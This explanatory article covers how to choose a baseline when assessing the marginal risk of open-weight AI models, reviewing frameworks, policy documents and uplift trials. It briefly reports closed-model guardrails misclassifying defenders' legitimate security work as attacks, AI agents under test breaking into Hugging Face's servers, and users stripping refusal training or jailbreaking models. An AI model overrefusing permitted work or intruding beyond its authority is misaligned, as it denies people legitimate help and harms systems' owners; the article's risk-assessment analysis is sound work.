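# What to compare an open-weight AI model against when assessing its marginal risk

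## Marginal risk and the need for a baseline

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies, universities and hobbyists use such models every day, and people who want to break into computer networks or build weapons can use them too. Developers and governments therefore usually judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what attackers could already do without it.

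Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge the assessor assumes an attacker already has. An assessor who assumes the attacker has only internet search will usually find that a capable model adds considerable risk, while one who also assumes access to the best commercial AI services may find that the same model adds almost none.

### Open and closed models

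A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces for a given input. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, and users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send it requests. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight.

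The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes a scale of access to AI models. It runs from models outsiders cannot use, through hosted apps, APIs and paid customisation, to downloadable weights and finally to weights published with all their code and training data. That last level is closer to what "open source" means in software. Most of the added risk comes when the weights become downloadable, because the developer can no longer control how people use the model.

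Some safeguards are built into the model, mainly the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Others belong to the service around the model and are not included when someone downloads it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction by treating safety measures as an attribute of the whole system.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
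|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In force, though users sometimes get round it | In the original file, but a user can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | Present only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring | The provider can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Bans and withdrawal | The provider can cut a user off or retire the model | No equivalent |
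| Repairs | The provider updates the model for everyone | Each user decides whether to take the new version |

Monitoring is the easiest of these to underrate. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and the company banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* pointed out that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the service. If the same person had run a downloaded model at home, no company would have seen the activity. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarised a similar view from Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance for businesses, that once others hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable".

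A developer cannot take back a release of an open-weight model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops some casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. Mistral AI distributed Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. A developer who withholds a model can still release it later, so underestimating the risk of a release is harder to correct than overestimating it.

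The contrast between open-weight and closed models is less sharp than it looks in the table. Users jailbreak closed models by finding prompts that get past the refusals, and some providers sell customisation that can also weaken safety training. A closed model is therefore a lower-risk baseline only to the extent that its safeguards work. Very large open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so many of their users rent it from companies that could in principle watch for abuse.

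### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk, in the definition Bengio and the other experts use, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Write R(T) for the risk from an attacker who has the tools T. If B is the attacker's baseline and M is the model under assessment, then

marginal risk of M = R(B with M) − R(B)

where "B with M" means everything in the baseline plus the model. Absolute risk is the total level, R(B with M), with nothing subtracted.

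Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an attacker poses 10 units of risk with internet search alone, 14 with search and closed models, 14 with search and the new open-weight model, and 15 with all three. The new model's marginal risk is 4 when measured against search alone, but 1 when measured against search plus closed models. Both calculations are correct, so the assessor needs other grounds for choosing which to report. Neither calculation establishes whether a total risk of 15 is acceptable.

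There is still a good reason to subtract the risk that exists without the model. Early in the debate, researchers showed that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, and others replied that the same information was on the public internet. A test can distinguish between these positions by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet, but not by recording the model's outputs alone.

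Instead of measuring R directly, researchers measure uplift, the improvement in a person's or a system's performance on some task after gaining a tool. Uplift indicates added risk only to the extent that the task reflects the hard part of an attack. For biological weapons, access to information may not be the main obstacle, in which case a gain on a knowledge quiz, whether large or small, would be weak evidence about added risk.

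### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., February 2024) gave the fullest early account of how to assess marginal risk. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations, including universities, civil society groups and companies with a stake in open models. Its six steps borrow from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack, how, and what defences exist. The steps apply to one kind of misuse at a time, and one of the paper's worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

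1. Threat identification. Name the misuse, the way it would happen, and the attackers with their resources. For software flaws these run from lone hackers to state-sponsored teams.
2. Existing risk. Establish how bad things are without open-weight models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw where a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, run the same tools on their own software first, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
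4. Evidence of marginal risk. Ask what open-weight models add to the first three. In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open-weight model. A closed provider can monitor use better, but looking for flaws is also ordinary security work, so it would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.
5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Defences change in response. Language models were already widening the reach of a popular bug-finding tool, and defenders know their own systems better than intruders do.
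6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the conclusion rests on, here that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models do not upset the balance between attack and defence.

The fourth step introduces the baseline but leaves the choice of it fairly open. The comparison can be with the world as it stands, or with a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. The second comparison is meant to include a close examination of how well API safeguards hold up, so that nobody simply assumes closed release is safe.

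*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for misuse involving software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. In the second case, users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and defences looked weak. The framework therefore assesses a model separately for each misuse, and the same model can add little risk for one and considerable risk for another.

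Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each common kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, covering targeted phishing emails, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, lacked the step on evidence of marginal risk. The researchers noted that an incomplete study can still be sound about what a model can do, but does not by itself establish that releasing the weights made society less safe. A study that never measured marginal risk is also no evidence that the risk is small.

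The 2024 finding of low marginal risk for software flaws is dated. It relied on the assumption in step six, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Those agents ran on closed models, so the break-in does not show that open-weight models are dangerous, but it does mean that an assessor today has to work through the steps again instead of citing the 2024 finding.

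### From a research paper to official documents

The US government took up the idea within months. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. The order used "dual-use foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health.

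NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Wide availability of the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if comparable models stayed closed.
- The risk exceeds what smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines, already pose.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

Marginal risk is a demanding test because it excludes any danger that a closed model or an older open-weight model poses equally. But NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. These positions are consistent if marginal risk is used to decide whether it is fair to regulate open-weight models more strictly than their alternatives, which is why NTIA introduced the concept. A low marginal risk does not show that a model is safe enough to release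 publicly.

NTIA found the evidence too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, in part by tracking how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already released, so proof that a release was dangerous may come only afterward.

In January 2025, Bengio and the other experts wrote that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since their interim edition of May 2024 that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate the risks of openness. As examples, they wrote that chatbots from 2023 had not significantly raised biological risk over internet access, but that the open release of image generators had been followed by a marked rise in sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. They added that regulators or companies must first set a level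 of total risk that they will tolerate, because otherwise small increases can add up over successive releases to a level that nobody would have approved all at once.

In their comments to NTIA, supporters of the marginal approach agreed at a high level that risk should be measured against a baseline, but not on what the baseline should include. Meta wanted a comparison with pre-existing technologies and closed models. GitHub listed closed AI, books and internet search. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, added smaller models whose spread would be harder to control. Several supporters develop or host open models and stand to gain from a baseline that makes the added risk look small, although the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has no such interest, also endorsed the marginal approach.

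### Why the baseline is in dispute in 2026

The choice of baseline mattered less when open-weight models were well behind closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are now less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. If attackers can already use slightly better closed models, a new open-weight release seems to add little risk, and a developer can support that claim with test results. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for its own open-weight release in August 2025, testing the model against the open and closed models then accessible (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The objection is that attackers don't really have the use of a closed model that refuses requests, keeps logs and bans users, so it should not count in full. Comparing a release with earlier open-weight models raises a different worry, because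 each release makes the next one's added risk look smaller. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose basing the scrutiny of a release on how it compares with the best closed models, but they also say that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm follows.

Money and geopolitics have intensified the debate over open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration weighed action against open models after Kimi K3 came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost. More than 70 companies signed a letter in defence of open weights, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not. In Anthropic's July 2026 post on open-weights models, he opposed a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models,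 open or closed, so that any extra risk from openness "should emerge from testing". Testing would help a great deal in establishing what an attacker can do with a model, but marginal risk also depends on what the attacker is presumed to have without it, which is a judgement that test results alone will not settle.

A decision to release a model also has to weigh benefits, which marginal risk excludes by design. Tse and colleagues group these benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. In investigating the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified the defenders' work as an attack. Kapoor and colleagues said that their six steps offer no way to weigh such benefits against the risks. The choice of baseline affects only the risk side of the decision, so even a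 well-chosen baseline cannot determine whether a developer should release a model.

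## Choosing what the attacker is assumed to have

Assessors have no standard baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) advised companies to decide in advance how much added harm they would accept, but acknowledged that the baseline was unclear. It could be the level of risk with or without current AI systems, and a baseline with current systems could include the company's own or only its competitors'. Two years later, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers were still using different baselines, comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

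Comparing a model with humans shows how skilled it is, but not what an attacker gains by having it. That leaves six baselines: search and ordinary tools, existing open-weight models, closed models whose safeguards work, closed models without safeguards, the developer's previous model, and the tools available on a fixed past date.

### An invented example

Suppose a research team wants to know how much a new open-weight model, M, would help attackers. The team recruits eight groups of similar people and gives them a harmless task that simulates one difficult step of an attack. Four groups each get a different set of existing tools, and the other four get the same sets plus M. The team records how often each group completes the task. The numbers below are invented.

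| Tools the attacker already has | Success without M | Success with M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 4% | 13% | 9 points |
| Search and existing open models | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Search, existing open models and a safeguarded closed model | 12% | 16% | 4 points |
| Search, existing open models and a closed model without safeguards | 22% | 22% | 0 points |

The team could truthfully report that the same model, M, adds 9, 3, 4 or 0 points. People succeed most often in the row where M adds nothing.

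The last column is in percentage points because ratios don't show how large the starting risk is. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill many more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. M more than triples the success rate of people who have only search, but that would also be true if the rates were 0.04% and 0.13%.

Small differences are also hard to measure. A trial needs roughly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 12% and 16%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A team running a much smaller trial could easily find no clear difference and wrongly conclude that M adds nothing.

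### Search and ordinary tools

Comparing M against a baseline of search engines, textbooks and ordinary software shows whether M gives attackers anything they could not get without AI. This was the main dispute over the early chatbots, and the comparison is still a sensible place to start for a kind of misuse that no earlier model has made easier.

The comparison becomes misleading once attackers have other models. In the example, people with search and existing open models already succeed 10% of the time, so 6 of M's 9 points were available without M. An assessor who reports 9 points as the effect of the release overstates that effect by 6 points.

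Assuming that attackers have only search can also make the danger look too small. People with search and M succeed 13% of the time, but people who also have existing open models and a safeguarded closed model succeed 16% of the time. An assessor who tests M only alongside search will miss the higher rate.

### Other AI models

Adding existing open-weight models to the baseline shows what the release changes for people who want a model they can run privately and without refusals. Any realistic account of what attackers have should include these models, because nobody can recall weights that have been released. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a particular release with other available models can be more useful for assessing its marginal risk than comparing it with the web. But it opposes basing open-weight release decisions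 on comparisons with previous open-weight releases, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

This baseline changes whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai was about to release an open-weight model that the company said rivals leading Western AI in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). If the claim is right, an assessor who includes that model in the baseline will find less added risk in the next release than they would have a month earlier. If the claim is exaggerated, the assessor will assume attackers have a capability they lack, and will underestimate the added risk.

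*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) warns against relying on other companies' model cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, use different tests or overstate performance. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. An assessor can at least download a competitor's open-weight model and run the same tests on it.

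Closed models are harder to place in a baseline because an attacker with an account can use only the capabilities the service allows. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* summarises an evaluation in which SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it. An assessor who includes Claude Opus 4.7 in the baseline at full capability would therefore assume that attackers get help the service mostly denies them.

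Comparing M with closed models that have working safeguards shows what releasing M adds for someone who can already open an account with the leading AI companies. The team has to test the closed models as customers get them, with refusals and filters on, and try to get past those safeguards about as hard as a real attacker would. A team that makes only plain requests will underestimate what determined users can extract from the closed models, so it will probably overestimate M's added risk.

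A provider can also remove the help a closed model gives attackers. In the example, the safeguarded closed model takes people from 10% to 12%. If its provider fixes the weakness behind those 2 points, people without M fall back to 10%. No one can do the same to M, and release-day test scores do not reflect that difference.

Some assessors instead count closed models as if they had no safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test whether M goes beyond what the best existing AI can do, and it matches what an attacker really has if someone has stolen the closed model's weights or found a jailbreak that defeats every protection. Otherwise the attacker is hypothetical. In the last row of the example, this baseline has a 22% success rate, which few real attackers could reach, so M appears to add nothing.

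That zero also leaves out a loss to defenders. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the gap between closed and open models gives cyber defenders time to prepare with the most capable closed systems before similar capabilities appear without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. An open-weight release that matched them would end this preparation time, but comparing it with closed models without safeguards would show no increase in risk.

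OpenAI counted closed models when it assessed gpt-oss, its August 2025 open-weight release, so how to treat safeguards is a practical question for developers. Published results often don't make clear whether safeguards were in place. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, found that leading companies rarely test their models both with and without safeguards, and argued that either result alone can be misleading. In the example, the two versions of the same closed model give baselines of 12% and 22%. A reader who sees only one of these numbers, without a description of the test conditions, can't tell which version was tested.

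### The developer's previous model and a fixed past date

Comparing M with the developer's previous model shows what has changed since the last assessment. This takes little extra work because the developer already has the older model and its test results. A large jump in results is a good reason to run fuller tests. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which AISI compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version.

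For a decision about release, though, this baseline has little to do with what attackers can use. M may look like a big step if the developer's last model was weak, even though other companies' models already do as much. If the last model was strong, M may look like a small step from a level of risk that nobody examined properly. When a company that has only published closed models releases weights for the first time, the new model might score the same as the old one on every capability test, but the company loses its ability to monitor users and cut them off.

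Comparing new systems with old ones is common in other fields, but there the new system usually replaces the old one. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a railway retires its old trains, matching their safety record keeps the total risk roughly the same. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for organisations considering replacing an existing process with AI.

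After an open-weight release, attackers have M in addition to their existing tools, so the relevant comparison is between those tools with and without M. Testing M head-to-head against the existing tools can give a different answer. In the example, people with search and M succeed 13% of the time, while people with search, existing open models and a safeguarded closed model succeed 12% of the time. M looks only 1 point better in that test, but adding it to the existing tools raises the success rate by 4 points.

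The last candidate is a fixed past date, which shows how much risk has changed since then. Under its mid-2025 policy, for instance, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before adding safeguards. This baseline stays the same when a competitor releases something more dangerous. But the older the date, the more of the difference will come from things other than the model being assessed, and it can be hard to reconstruct what people could do at the time. Testers can deny participants AI tools, but it is harder to keep them away from everything that has appeared on the internet since 2023.

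### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, giving the attacker, for example, only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies do not consistently specify which type they use. They recommend that developers do so and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Because small increases can accumulate under post-AI baselines, they also recommend that developers be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

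An assessor who uses 2023 as the pre-AI date has to decide whether the comparison group may use the chatbots of the time, since ChatGPT was already popular. A post-AI baseline made up of the highest-scoring models could leave out the models attackers find most useful, because the most capable models do not necessarily enable the most risk. Going by SaferAI's results, an attacker with a cybersecurity task might get more from GLM-5.2 than from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7.

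The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, described a similar choice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). Under "static historical standards", a developer sets its risk thresholds at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjusts them. Under marginal risk assessment, the developer considers what its model adds to what is already possible. The Forum uses "marginal" only when the baseline moves, although a comparison with a fixed 2023 baseline also measures a difference in risk.

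Static standards are consistent and easy to check against. The Forum objects that they could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, that developers may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards, and that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal assessment adapts to those changes, but it permits "risk creep", in which many individually small increases add up, and it lets an irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The Forum did not choose between the two approaches. Its members sell AI models and would bear the cost of a strict fixed standard, so their complaint about competitive handicap deserves some caution. It still has some merit, because a rule that binds only the most careful company may do little for safety.

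### Substitutes and complements

A richer baseline can make a new model look either less or more dangerous. In the invented example, adding existing open models to the baseline reduces M's contribution from 9 points to 3, and then adding a safeguarded closed model raises it to 4.

Whether a tool reduces or increases M's contribution depends on how the two work together. Two tools are substitutes if having one reduces what the other adds, and complements if having one increases it. Write s for the success rate with a given set of tools, B for the tools the attacker starts with, and C for the tool that the assessor is thinking of adding to the baseline. Then calculate

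[s(B, C and M) − s(B and C)] − [s(B and M) − s(B)]

The first bracket is what M adds for someone who has C, and the second is what M adds for someone who does not. C and M are substitutes if the result is negative and complements if it is positive.

For existing open models the sum is (13 − 10) − (13 − 4), or −6. These models do much the same job as M. They raise the success rate from 4% to 10% for people who have only search, but leave it at 13% for people who already have M. For the safeguarded closed model the sum is (16 − 12) − (13 − 10), or +1. The closed model adds 2 points for people without M and 3 points for people with it, so M adds 4 points for people who have the closed model, compared with 3 for people who don't.

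This could happen, for example, if the closed model is stronger but refuses some requests, while M is weaker but refuses nothing, so each covers part of what the other lacks. Without safeguards, the closed model would do everything M can do and more, so M would add nothing. The closed model can therefore complement M when its safeguards work and substitute for M when they don't.

An assessor has to test the tools in combination, because it isn't possible to work out which case applies from separate scores for each tool. Separately, M adds 9 points to search and existing open models add 6, but together they add 9, not 15.

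Attackers also don't necessarily use a tool just because it exists. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing misuse. Attackers would have to know about the competitor's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Their brief is about safeguards on deployed models, but the conditions apply equally to the claim that a new open-weight release is harmless because something similar is already available.

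Trial organisers give participants the best existing open model and perhaps show them how to run it. A real attacker might never have heard of that model, or might lack the hardware or patience to set it up. In that case, the 10% baseline in the example is too high and M adds more than 3 points, particularly if M is easy to use and comes from a famous company. The size of this error differs between a novice and a well-funded group, so a single baseline for all attackers can only be a rough average.

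### Matching the baseline to the decision

A developer deciding whether to release M should use a current baseline: search, the open models in circulation, and closed models with their safeguards as effective as they currently are. In the example, M adds 4 points to that baseline, an increase the developer can prevent by withholding M.

To decide whether total risk is tolerable, an assessor should compare everything attackers would have after the release with a fixed-date baseline. If the search-only rate of 4% stands in for the chosen date, success has risen to 16%, an increase of 12 points. The 9-point increase in the first row is the wrong figure to use, because the people in that row had M and search but none of the other models now available. If a government had decided to tolerate an increase of at most 10 points, existing models would already account for 8, and the 4 points added by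 M would bring the total to 12, which is over the limit.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the difference against each declared baseline, which is good advice here too because the two numbers can lead to different actions. If the increase since the fixed date is large but M adds almost nothing, withholding M will not help much, and the government should look at defences or at the models already in use.

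The main argument against a current baseline is that it ties a developer's standards to other people's behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft on this point, because Microsoft considers what its models add to currently available tools, including open-weight models, and its assessment therefore depends on the risks other companies will accept. Koessler and colleagues worry about also counting systems that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

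Another problem arises when several developers each make the others' contribution redundant. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. Each of the three could say that its own participation adds less than 3 percentage points. The commenter called the scenario oversimplified, and it concerns building AI, not releasing weights, but the arithmetic applies to any group of close substitutes.

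Williams and colleagues describe a legal version of this problem. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold them all liable. A current baseline measures what one developer can change by acting alone. It is not a good measure of responsibility, and a developer who cites a low marginal figure as proof that it behaved well is misusing the figure.

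A fixed-date baseline has the opposite fault, because it counts changes that the developer did not cause. In the last row of the example, M adds nothing, but the success rate is still 18 points above the search-only level. A strict limit based on that increase would block M, along with any benefits it has for research or defence, without making anyone safer. The baseline also stays the same when defences improve, so a simulated task that was a fair test in 2023 may later overstate what attackers can achieve in practice.

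The choice of date also needs a justification. Chen and colleagues point out that organisations usually accept an existing process because it has not yet failed badly or because nothing better is available, rather than because anyone has measured its risk. People may have accepted the risks of 2023 for the same reasons. A government that adopts that year as its standard should estimate what the risk was then and explain why it was acceptable.

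## Internet search as the comparison in trials with people

The best-known experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous things use internet search as the baseline. Researchers call these experiments uplift trials, and the design comes from medicine.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers pick a task that stands in for a difficult step of an attack and recruit people with roughly the skills of the attackers they have in mind. They randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Random assignment spreads talent, experience and motivation fairly evenly between the two groups, so if the group with the model does better by more than luck would explain, the model is probably the reason. Both groups have internet access because an attacker who downloads a model can also search the internet.

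The researchers should also choose the main outcome before the trial and register it publicly, because anyone who measures twenty things can usually find one afterwards that looks alarming, or one that looks reassuring. The experts who grade the work should not know which arm it came from.

Tests without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine and then an hour with both search and Llama 3 405B. People usually get further in the second hour whatever tools they have, so any improvement could come partly from the extra time. A comparison group that used only search for both hours would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time.

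### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 12 teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and eight experts scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

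Only four teams had the internet alone, so the trial could not detect small effects. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could pick up a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. An extra team, skilled at getting round chatbot safeguards, scored highest, apparently because its members read the academic literature carefully. The trial is a poor guide to open-weight models because one of the chatbots refused many detailed questions and the researchers did not test any model without guardrails.

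Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Their conclusion on publication, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was the bolder claim that large language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did the same five research tasks, and experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. The biologists had a research version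 of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards, so expertise may not explain the difference between the groups.

Because OpenAI made many comparisons, it applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one, and none of the differences were statistically significant after that correction. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. The same data could therefore have led to a different main finding, which is a good argument for naming one main outcome in advance. OpenAI described the uplift as "at most" mild and too small to be conclusive.

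Meta's trial is the most relevant of these to open-weight releases, because Meta was about to publish the weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 connected to web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and software for running code. Including these tools was sensible, since a real attacker could add similar ones. Meta found no significant uplift overall or for the 70B and 405B versions separately, and judged the risk to be low that the release would increase danger from chemical or biological weapons.

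The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that every study with an internet comparison had found only a non-significant effect. In contrast, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, though such examples do not measure uplift.

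### A trial in a laboratory

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how.

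The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Other results favoured the models. People with models had higher success rates at four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one registered in advance, but it uses far more of the data than the main outcome, which is based on nine successes.

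The benefit was smaller than one might expect from the models' scores on biology tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

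The trial used only closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates from benchmarks that open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year. If so, attackers can by now download models roughly as good as those in the trial. Newer models may help more, but the trial did not test them.

A later trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights returned to assessing written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers set their thresholds in advance and confirmed material uplift over a search engine only for radiological weapons. Their paper also lists a study of 57 novices that found a large effect, with those who had models 4.16 times as accurate as those who did not.

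Gupta and colleagues had one group write plans with the model from the start, while another wrote plans with search on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Testing both is useful because an attacker may already have a plan that needs fixing. But no group revised its plans on the second day with search alone, so the estimate for revision mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day's work. Meta's hacking exercise had the same problem.

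### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "negligible"

When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect a gap that big. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed them. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

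That chance is called the trial's power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

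A rise from 5% to 7.5% is a 1.5-fold increase, about the size of the average effect that Hong and colleagues estimated. By the formula, detecting it would take 7.85 × 0.1169 ÷ 0.000625, or about 1,470 people per arm. That is 2,940 in all, 19 times as many as took part in the laboratory trial. With 75 per arm, the chance of detecting the rise is about one in ten.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per arm |
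|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 150 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
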